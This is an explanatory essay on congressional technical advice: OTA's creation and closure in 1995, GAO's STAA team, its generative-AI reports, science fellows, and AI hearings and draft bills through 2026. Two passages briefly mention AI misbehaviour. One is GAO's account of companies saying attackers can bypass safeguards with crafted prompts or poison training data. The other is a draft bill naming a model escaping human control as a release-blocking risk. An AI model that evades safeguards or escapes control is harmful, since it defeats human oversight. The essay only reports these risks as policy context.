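# Technical Expertise in the US Congress: The Office of Technology Assessment and AI

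## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked and why Congress closed it, 1972–1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that studied new technologies for lawmakers. Congress created it in 1972, first funded it in fiscal year 1974 and ended its funding in 1995. Its main product was the technology assessment, a study of a technology's likely good and bad effects that set out policy options for lawmakers and left the choice to them. Members have tried repeatedly to bring the office back, most recently with a bill in October 2026, and the emergence of artificial intelligence (AI) as a subject for legislation has renewed the debate over OTA.

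Congress creates an agency through one law, called an authorization, and funds it through another, called an appropriation, which usually covers one year. Congress can therefore close an agency by leaving it out of an appropriation, which is how it closed OTA without repealing the 1972 act that authorized it. Members rely on staff for day-to-day advice. Personal staff work for one member and cover many subjects, while committee staff usually specialize in the subjects their committee handles. Two agencies larger than OTA serve Congress as a whole. The General Accounting Office (GAO), renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, audits federal programs. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers research questions from members and their staff.

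### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had no independent way to check technical claims from the executive branch. Committees were voting large sums for scientific programs, and their expert witnesses often came from the agencies that wanted the money. Senator Edward L. Bartlett, who introduced a bill for a congressional science office in August 1963, said committees were taking their advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money." In 1970 Representative Emilio Daddario, whose subcommittee had worked on the problem since 1963, argued that Congress could not be an equal branch of government while it got nearly all its technical information from the executive. In the House debate of 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher described members as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. He wanted members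 to ask agency witnesses sharper questions and put better alternatives to them.

These speeches come from the main history of the office, the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, last updated in 2020. Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, adds that many people saw the new office as one of several moves by Congress to take back authority from President Richard Nixon.

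Congress created OTA in 1972 over the objections of opponents who worried about the cost of another bureaucracy and wanted to give the job to CRS or GAO instead. The chairman who closed OTA in 1995 made nearly the same argument.

### How OTA produced an assessment

The 1972 act put OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, with the director as a nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. An advisory council, made up of ten members of the public and the heads of GAO and CRS, reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested, but OTA could not run its own laboratories.

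The fullest account of the agency's working method appears in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a paper attacking the agency, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Warner counted 15 stages from the first talk with committee staff to the closing of the file.

Each assessment began with a request from a committee chair, the board, or the director, who had to consult the board first. A chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. In practice the idea often started inside OTA, whose staff kept in touch with committee staff and suggested topics that a committee might then request. A screening group considered how much interest Congress had in the subject, how it would use the study, and who had a stake in the answer. The board then decided whether to approve the proposal. Its meetings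 averaged less than an hour, and it usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation, because OTA's staff and the board members' aides had settled their differences beforehand.

A small team took over, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. To bring together people with opposed interests, it convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 members, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticize the work. The team hired specialists in universities and industry to do large parts of the research, wrote a draft, and collected comments from as many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers. The team could reject any comment, but the draft went to the director and then the board with a memo listing the major criticisms and OTA's responses. The board's final review normally took about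 two weeks.

A finished report ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average. It set out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later said this suited a legislature because many members "do not want to be told what to do" and want the choices, with the case for and against each. The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government, by contrast generally bring experts to a consensus on what Congress should do, he said.

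Such a procedure may not produce objectivity. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that OTA hid the value judgments involved in framing any study and never found a good way to include the views of ordinary citizens. One former OTA staff member called the complaint about participation "outrageous" because so many outsiders took part. Both can be right, because those outsiders were mostly experts and representatives of organized groups.

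OTA completed 15 to 20 full assessments a year in the mid-1980s. It issued about 750 publications in its lifetime, including background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Congress capped its staff at 130 from fiscal 1978 and at 143 from fiscal 1985 until the office closed, although contractors added to the workforce. OTA's annual appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in fiscal 1992.

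### Early complaints and the missile defense paper

OTA pleased few people in its first years. Representative Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, while critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. Members complained of too many short studies under the first director, Daddario, and then complained under the second, Russell Peterson, that long-range studies were crowding out what committees needed. A House subcommittee held hearings and concluded in 1978 that no other agency of Congress could do OTA's job. But in 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, passed on his colleagues' complaints that the studies duplicated other agencies' work, ran over budget and sat in a warehouse. OTA replied that contracts overran mainly because it hired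 outside specialists early, let them help define the study, and then gave them more to do. By Warner's account, OTA slowly won acceptance under its third director, John Gibbons, who took office in 1979.

The worst dispute came in 1984, over a paper produced without much of the usual procedure. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan had called for research toward a defense that would end the threat from nuclear missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars." OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became secretary of defense three decades later, to judge whether it could work. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) examined lasers, particle beams and similar weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the first minutes of flight when the engines are still burning.

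A rising missile is a good target because it gives off great heat, breaks more easily than a warhead and still carries its full payload, but there is little time to hit it. A booster like that of the American MX missile burns for three minutes and stops at an altitude of about 200 kilometers. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a booster of about the same size, carrying 25 percent less payload, could burn out in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometers, still inside the atmosphere, which some beam weapons cannot penetrate. The Soviet Union could therefore counter the new weapons by building faster-burning boosters. Carter concluded, as Warner quotes him, that the prospect of a successful defense of this kind was "so remote" that it should not be the basis of public expectations or national policy.

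Carter's study was a background paper, a lesser category that did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without approval. Two senators wanted it for a hearing. OTA sent it to the board on a Monday, one of the senators released it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Gibbons read large sections of it to the Foreign Relations Committee. Commentators took it for OTA's official judgment.

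In June the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, which the department said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions." Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critique to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three commended the study and told him not to withdraw it. Warner dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defense but offered evidence only about Townes. He missed a better objection. Carter thanks Kent by name in the paper's acknowledgments, so at least one reviewer was already familiar with it.

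Critics also accused Carter of publishing secrets. Carter, who had full access to classified studies, wrote that the important physics was well known and that an unclassified paper could give an adequate picture. But OTA was careless to publish the paper without a formal clearance after an Army official had warned that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices.

Although Warner was angry, he did not want OTA closed. He thought its quality controls were as careful as GAO's, but he asked for board approval of every publication, better balanced panels, and stricter handling of classified material. Senator Jesse Helms went further in 1988, calling OTA's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted" and most of its other reports useless or irrelevant. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, defended OTA in 2016, saying it could see that the technology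 would not work as its backers claimed and had reported this.

### The fight of 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, beginning with Congress. Ron Packard of California became chairman of the House subcommittee that writes Congress's own appropriation. The subcommittee voted on June 8, 1995, to eliminate OTA, according to the American Institute of Physics's policy bulletin. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, had offered to accept a smaller budget.

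Packard made his case on the House floor on June 21 (Congressional Record, 1995). He said that CRS had a science division, GAO had scientists, and the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the rest. He conceded that OTA "has done a good job," but complained that some of its reports had come too late to be of any value and that it had refused to study the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas on which the government lost billions.

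When the bill reached the Senate, Daniel Inouye of Hawaii answered the argument agency by agency. He said GAO was an organization of "auditors and accountants, not scientists," CRS was busy with members' requests, and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, had its own work. All of them, he added, could expect less money or more duties.

The main attempt to save OTA in the House came from a Republican, Amo Houghton of New York. He proposed to abolish it as a separate agency and move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million and eliminating about 50 of its 190 jobs. On June 21 the House voted 228–201 to substitute Houghton's plan for a simpler amendment by Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who wanted to keep OTA where it was. It then rejected the amended text, 213–214. Democrats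 protested that the chair had closed that vote while two of their members stood in front of him with their voting cards out. The two votes explain why CRS gives incompatible accounts of the outcome, stating in one passage that the plan failed and quoting in another a Senate report saying that the House had adopted it.

Some Republicans who had backed Houghton also felt cheated, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), and House leaders agreed to set the result aside. The next day the House voted again and adopted Houghton's plan, 220–204, with the support of about thirty Republicans, but the plan later died. The roll call is in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995).

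The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to close OTA. It also opposed the merger because it expected the merger to damage CRS. On July 20 the Senate voted 54–45 against an amendment by Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. According to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995), the amendment would have given OTA $15 million while the Librarian of Congress planned a merger with GAO and the Government Printing Office. A week later negotiators from the two chambers dropped the House's $15 million for OTA. They agreed with Senator Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury," according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). On September 28 Houghton (1995), in *In Memoriam*, thanked OTA's staff on behalf of the House, and OTA closed the next day.

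### Why OTA lost

Packard's stated reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work, but the evidence for this is thin. In the debates on the amendments, he named agencies that could take over OTA's work but no OTA study that another agency had repeated. The Senate committee that also wanted to close OTA called OTA's methods and management "quite different" from those of CRS. Packard's bill cut GAO's budget by 15 percent and kept CRS's flat, so neither had spare money for the work they were supposed to absorb. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002. The agencies did study some of the same subjects, but only OTA combined long studies by outside experts with a governing board drawn from both parties.

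The charge that OTA was slow is better supported. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived "well after the decisions had been made." A Congress lasts two years and an assessment could take as long, so a chair who requested one in the first spring might receive it after the bill had passed or the next election had taken place. OTA made up for some of this with briefings, testimony and interim findings. Representative Michael Oxley asked it in September 1994 what new wiretapping requirements would cost telephone companies, and he had preliminary results by the following June. Slowness probably lost OTA some support, but members had complained about it for years while continuing to raise the office's budget, so it does not explain why Congress closed OTA in 1995.

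Perceived bias is harder to weigh, because Packard did not allege it when the House debated the amendments and praised OTA's staff as "good, solid professionals." But a 2004 article in the journal *The New Atlantis* named belief in OTA's bias as the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving it. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's working life until January 1995, so every request from a House committee had come through a Democratic chair. Yet the bias explanation does not predict the behavior of two Republican senators who were on OTA's board in 1984. That year, Orrin Hatch asked the Ethics Committee to look into the missile paper, and Ted Stevens warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA, but in 1995 both put their names to the Hollings amendment to save it.

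Support for OTA in Congress seems to have depended a good deal on knowing the agency well. Houghton, Oxley and the Democrat George Brown, who all defended it in the House, had served on its board, and other defenders ran committees or subcommittees that used its studies. An ordinary member could ask for a briefing or a background paper but not a full assessment, and critics complained that OTA served "a very narrow constituency." The floor testimonials do not show how many members had ever used it. Its influence was also hard to identify. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* said only that a report "occasionally" had an identifiable effect. One of the defenders' best examples was a study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, which they said had helped save $368 million.

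The most directly supported explanation is that Republican leaders wanted a visible cut. Packard introduced the bill as "an important occasion in a symbolic sense" and told members that the vote on OTA would test whether they were serious about downsizing their own agencies. The money hardly mattered, since Packard's bill was $26 million under its spending ceiling, more than OTA's entire budget. Houghton's plan would have lowered the bill's total slightly, because it gave CRS $15 million and took $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress. Packard still fought it, arguing that the Library would lose 306 jobs, and before the final House vote he told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was strongly opposed. GAO, with a budget twenty times the size of OTA's, could keep operating after a cut of a quarter over two years. OTA was small enough to abolish outright, and too few members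 had worked with it to prevent that.

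## What Congress has relied on since 1995

GAO began doing technology assessments like OTA's in 2002, with a pilot study of biometrics, the use of fingerprints, faces and other physical traits to identify travelers at the border. Congress directed GAO to build on the pilot, but progress was slow. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about as many as OTA finished in one year in the mid-1980s.

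In January 2019, again at Congress's direction, GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team. The team began with 49 staff and planned to grow to 140.

### The 2019 study of Congress's needs

In 2018, Congress ordered a study of whether the legislative branch should have a separate body for advice on science and technology, and whether such a body would duplicate existing services. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises governments on management, was working on the study while GAO was setting up STAA.

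NAPA reported that the number of committee staff fell 38 percent from 1981 to 2015. Hearings fell 63 percent between the 96th Congress (1979–1980) and the 114th (2015–2016). Congress therefore had fewer specialists and examined fewer questions in public. These figures cover every subject Congress deals with, so they do not show that science suffered more than taxes or farming.

NAPA looked at six kinds of support on science and technology and found gaps in four: finding outside experts, informal consultation, short and medium-length reports, and horizon scanning (the search for technologies that will matter in a decade or so). Horizon scanning was the largest gap. NAPA considered strengthening the existing agencies, creating a new one, or strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office, and it chose the third option. GAO and CRS would both do more, and Congress would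 set up an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor and a council to coordinate the work.

The study did not evaluate a revival of OTA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stated reason was that Congress had been building up technology assessment inside GAO since 2002. This reason is weak, because those efforts had produced 16 assessments in 18 years and Congress had asked specifically about a separate body. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether a restored OTA would do better than STAA.

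CRS remains the easiest agency for members and their staff to consult about AI. It publishes background reports on the technology and pending bills, and answers individual requests in confidence. But its analysts work mainly from existing research. CRS has no program of long assessments with panels of outside experts, and it does not recommend policy.

### STAA's growth and output

STAA met its staffing target early. It had 157 people in fiscal 2023 and 166 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a report congressional appropriators requested on the team's work. Both figures exceed the 143-person cap Congress had set for OTA. The staff held over 100 advanced degrees, including 42 doctorates.

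It is less clear whether STAA has kept growing. GAO projected that STAA would have 175 staff in fiscal 2025 if Congress provided the money, but Congress held GAO's appropriation at $811.9 million for both fiscal 2025 and 2026. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, GAO's acting head, Williams Brown (2026), asked the Senate for $860 million and warned that even this increase would leave the agency with about 10 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. She gave no separate staff or budget figure for STAA. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* limits recruitment mainly to the most essential vacancies, which makes further growth unlikely.

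STAA published six technology assessments in 2024, well below OTA's rate in the mid-1980s. The comparison is a little unfair because STAA's staff also do other work. They issued 23 audit reports in fiscal 2024 and contributed expertise to 212 GAO reports in calendar 2024. They also write Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page summaries that usually take three months. GAO had issued 53 of these by early 2025, and STAA had completed 32 full assessments between 2019 and then. Williams Brown's April 2026 list has 44 titles, but it includes unfinished work.

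Much of the team's help never appears in a report. In 2024 it gave committees and members more than 90 technical consultations, some within a day, including comments on draft bills and questions for witnesses at hearings. GAO's chief scientist holds weekly office hours in a House office building, and in 2024 GAO officials contacted more than 150 members who did not lead a committee or subcommittee. OTA might have lasted longer if it had done as much for ordinary members. Even so, staff from only 50 members' personal offices, fewer than one in ten, attended the science events GAO held in that building in the first year or so.

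GAO maintains that it has "substantially closed the gaps" that NAPA found. It bases this self-assessment on counts of publications, meetings and requests, which are good evidence that STAA is active but much weaker evidence that members understand technology better as a result.

### How STAA makes an assessment

GAO can start a technology assessment when a committee or member requests one, when a law or committee report directs it to, or on its own initiative. It often acts on its own initiative when several committees are likely to need the same information. A 2023 study of fusion energy, for example, was meant for four committees and eight members. GAO prioritizes work that the law requires, but in early 2025 it reported that it had responded to every science and technology request it had received.

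The team reviews the literature and interviews experts, many of them found with the National Academies' help. It then describes the current state of the technology and sets out policy options, as OTA did. It follows a design handbook that GAO published in 2021 after a year of public review. GAO staff check the facts, and then the relevant federal agencies and a group of outside experts from industry, universities, government and nonprofits review the draft. A standing group of 23 outside advisers, the Polaris Council, meets three times a year to comment on the program as a whole. On its advice, STAA made its policy options more specific and began to identify who could carry out each one.

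STAA's procedure resembles OTA's, but its governance is quite different. A board of twelve senators and representatives approved OTA's major studies and appointed its director. STAA has no such board and no statute of its own for this work. It answers to the comptroller general, who heads GAO and whom the president nominates for a 15-year term. This arrangement spares STAA the partisan quarrels that OTA's board sometimes had, and Congress cannot close the team by deleting one line from an appropriation, as it did with OTA. But STAA also lacks a group of members who know its work well and have a reason to defend it, and a comptroller general with other priorities could let it shrink without a vote in either chamber.

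Being part of an audit agency also affects which work STAA does. GAO's main job is to examine how federal agencies spend money and run programs, and 96 percent of its study resources in fiscal 2025 went to work that Congress had requested or required. STAA's audits end in recommendations to particular agencies, and GAO can follow up on them. Agencies had carried out 94 of the 210 recommendations that STAA made between 2019 and early 2025. An assessment of a technology that private companies are developing has no such recipient. It offers options to policymakers in general, who can ignore them.

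### Four reports on generative AI

STAA's studies of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, are an example of how the process works on a fast-moving subject. Two Democratic senators, Markey (2023) of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, wrote to GAO on June 22, 2023. They asked for a "detailed technology assessment" of generative AI's potential harms and how to mitigate them. GAO had agreed by the end of the month, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*.

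The first report, GAO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on June 20, 2024, almost exactly a year after the letter, but did not answer it. The report is a primer on how the technology works, how it differs from earlier AI and how industries might use it. GAO searched publications from 2022 to 2024 and interviewed eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. GAO concluded that the benefits and risks were still unclear for many applications, and it did not independently confirm the industry uses it listed. The report's table of commercial models stopped at April 2024, so it left out GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May.

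GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in October, describes how companies develop and release their models. The companies described benchmark tests, reviews by teams from several disciplines, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They acknowledged that their models could still make errors, show bias and be manipulated, for instance by attackers who wrote prompts to get around safeguards or planted bad material in the training data. The companies did not give GAO detailed information about their training data beyond what they had already published. GAO again relied on interviews and company documents, so the report is a useful account of what developers said they did rather than an independent test of whether their safeguards worked.

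STAA addressed the senators' question about harms in its third report, published in April 2025. Work on it had begun in November 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the project database of EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. GAO examined generative AI's effects on the environment and on people, as well as policy options. It found that the technology used large amounts of energy and water, but that estimates of its effects varied widely because data were scarce. For the effects on people, it focused on five risks, which Akin Gump's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI’s Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) lists as unsafe systems, poor data privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintentional bias and a lack of accountability.

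The senators had by then waited 22 months. They had written in the first year of one Congress and received their answer in the next, after Peters had lost the chairmanship. OTA's critics had complained of the same kind of delay. GAO's delay came partly from its decision to write two descriptive reports first, and it is hard to see why senators worried about harms needed a survey of commercial products before anything else.

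The last of the four, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out in July and covers the government's own use of the technology. GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI and examined the inventories of AI uses filed by all but the Defense Department, which does not have to file one. The inventories listed 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Officials at ten of the 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policies, such as rules on data privacy, could hinder adoption, and officials at four said the technology changed too fast for them to write policies for it. This evidence is much firmer than that in the earlier reports because GAO could work from official records instead of companies' accounts of themselves.

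There is little sign that the series changed a bill. *Senator Markey Applauds GAO’s Report* (2025), from the senator's office, welcomed the third report and quoted him on the "Dickensian quality" of AI's environmental costs and benefits. Markey had requested the study, so his praise is a modest result.

Consultation seems to have brought GAO closer to lawmaking. In 2023 and 2024 its experts advised committees and members' staff on AI at least 67 times. They also commented on 17 draft bills in those years, most likely not all about AI, since the subjects included training in quantum cybersecurity and preparation for infectious diseases. They advised one committee's staff for six months, sometimes replying within 24 hours, before the committee met to amend and vote on several important AI bills. GAO did not name the bills, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts to see what the advice changed.

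### GAO in 2026

GAO's main AI report of early 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, was an audit covering 13 purchases of AI at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. GAO staff analyzed 44 contracts and agreements and found that none of the four agencies was systematically recording what it had learned from its purchases. GAO recommended that each of them start, and all four agreed. Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had requested the audit, which took 18 months.

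This solid work on a narrow question will help agencies write better contracts, but it offers little to a member of Congress deciding what the law should require of companies that build AI. In April 2026, STAA also issued its second paper on emerging technologies, which covers neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit.

GAO has also become involved in a dispute unrelated to technology. It has repeatedly found that President Donald Trump's administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had appropriated. In 2025 House members tried unsuccessfully to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to stop it from suing over withheld money without Congress's approval, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026).

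On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to lead GAO. Peters criticized Republicans for skipping the deliberations of a bipartisan commission of ten members of Congress that by law recommends candidates to the president. Some Republicans also had doubts, including John Curtis of Utah, who was concerned that the choice was too partisan (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, but Tillis was keeping it out of a vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). In September, a coalition of organizations from across the political spectrum had argued that Congress should appoint the head of GAO itself (Newhouse, 2026, *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head*).

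None of these critics was complaining about STAA, but the team could still suffer because it shares GAO's budget and leader. The founders of OTA wanted advice that did not depend on the executive branch, and a GAO run by a former White House budget official might not provide it. On the other hand, GAO's size and wide usefulness probably helped it survive the House's attempt to halve its funding.

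### Borrowed experts

Congress also gets technical help from fellows, specialists who work temporarily in a member's or committee's office and are usually paid by an outside organization. Fellows work alongside the staff who write bills, so they can answer questions during a negotiation, which a GAO team generally cannot do.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the best-known program since 1973. The program brings around 30 scientists and engineers, most with doctorates, to Congress each year. Scientific and engineering societies choose and pay most of them, and AAAS provides the training. The fellows then interview with congressional offices and agree on a one-year placement. Rush Holt, the physicist who defended OTA's missile study, first came to Capitol Hill as a congressional fellow in 1982.

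TechCongress, founded in 2015 by former House aide Travis Moore, does much the same for computer scientists, engineers and other technologists. Foundations provide most of its money. Fellows arrange their own placements with interested offices, and the standard stay is about a year. It has placed more than 100 people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, recruits and trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields. It helps them find positions of up to two years in Congress, federal agencies or research institutes.

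Horizon's funding became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both important in AI legislation. The main donors to Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and steer it toward licensing rules that large AI companies could meet more easily than small ones.

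In December Politico reported that AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate with support from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Two of the fellows worked for Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI legislation.

Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows which policies to support and that they take direction from the offices where they work. That addresses the charge that it instructs fellows, but a funder can also influence Congress by paying for people who already think a certain problem is the important one. It is difficult to tell how much this has mattered, because offices rarely credit staff publicly for drafting bills and the fellows' part in AI legislation is mostly undocumented. Members can also reject their fellows' advice.

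Turnover is another problem. A new fellow needs time to learn how Congress works, and a one-year placement covers only half of a two-year Congress. Some offices hire their fellows permanently. Otherwise the fellow leaves, often before the bill they were working on is finished, and the office has to find a replacement or do without.

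## AI hearings and bills, 2023–2026

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames the closing of OTA, which he thinks left members "frequently befuddled" and short of trustworthy information. Congress's dependence on outside sources is easy to document, but the hearings and bills since 2023 only partly support the inference that this dependence explains the lack of a law.

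### Who informs members

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned the company's head, Sam Altman. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senators asked about jobs, elections, copyright, local news and whether to create a new agency. Some came well prepared, including Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, who cited research in which language models predicted people's answers to opinion surveys, and asked whether campaigns could use such models to sway voters. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, did less well when he read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

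Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana offered the hypothesis that "many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence" and asked the witnesses which rules to adopt. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, a set of safety tests, and outside audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senators names of other people.

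The offer was remarkable because Altman headed a company facing regulation, but the senators did not simply adopt his program. Kennedy had asked all three witnesses the question about rules, and the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published that September included legal liability for harm, which was not on Altman's list, as well as licensing.

The bigger problem with relying on a company is that its advice can change. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous." In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI may have had good reasons, since its models had become far more capable. But a committee without its own experts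 has trouble telling whether the company changed its advice because of new evidence or a new business interest.

In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI for senators, with more than 150 outside participants in all. The 22 guests at the first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Labor and civil rights leaders also attended, as did Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit algorithms. Hawley stayed away, objecting that Congress was taking private advice from monopolists. Participants' written statements are public but the discussions are not, so outsiders cannot tell which of the executives' claims anyone challenged. In a plan published in May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues urged at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and left most regulatory questions to the committees.

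The House prepared more openly. In February 2024 its leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which consulted more than 100 experts. Its chairman, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and his Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, has a degree in computer science. The members also included Bill Foster, a physicist who had worked at the Fermilab accelerator laboratory, and Don Beyer, who was studying machine learning. In December 2024 the task force published 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It favored gradual regulation by the agencies that already oversee each industry, and it recommended further study of whether a federal law should override state laws.

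Few members know as much as these four. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported in September 2026 that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors had told Axios they had rarely or never used AI. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no." Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a "primer." Others were astonished at their colleagues. Senator John Hickenlooper said he used AI for everything, and Beyer, who went on to get a master's degree in machine learning, said he preferred Anthropic's Claude. The interviews were not a representative survey, so they cannot show what share of Congress avoids AI.

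They also measure use rather than understanding. Tim Kaine, a Virginia senator whose main experience of AI was a tool that summarized his email badly, argued that he did not need to use AI to write laws about it, because he had read a lot and trusted his own judgment. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. Pallone is right about whether to regulate, but his comparison is less helpful on how, because a drug law can name a molecule that a chemist can test for, whereas an AI law has to define a changing set of abilities. Regular use of a chatbot would not solve that problem either, since it reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

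The Senate's rules also limit what its staff can learn by using AI at work. In 2026 its administrators approved the first three chatbots for use with official data: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* explains that the approved version of Copilot does not search shared folders or email on its own. Many of the bills' sponsors worry about agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, but staff who know AI only through this tool will have seen little of them. The approval memo, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, suggests using Copilot for research, analysis and briefing material, so a company's chatbot now does some of the work that staff might once have asked CRS to do.

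### Who drafts the text

Members of Congress rarely write bills themselves. Lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn their ideas into legal language. These lawyers specialize in drafting, not AI, so the technical content has to come from elsewhere. For example, a draft moratorium on building AI data centers, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), bears the mark of the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel. Part of its technical content came from open letters by AI researchers and executives, which the draft quotes at length.

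Companies also draft legislation. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had presented lawmakers with a confidential draft bill. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control.

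TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposed procedure for blocking a model. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a risk above the threshold would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend the model.

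TechSpot joked that the threshold would apparently allow a model that causes $999 million in damage, but the word "imminently" is a more serious problem. Evaluators can test whether a model finds software flaws or gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, but to forecast deaths from those results, they must guess who will use the model and what defenses those users will face. Although the threshold sets an exact number of deaths, it doesn't specify exactly how likely they must be to justify blocking a release, and a company could exploit that uncertainty in court.

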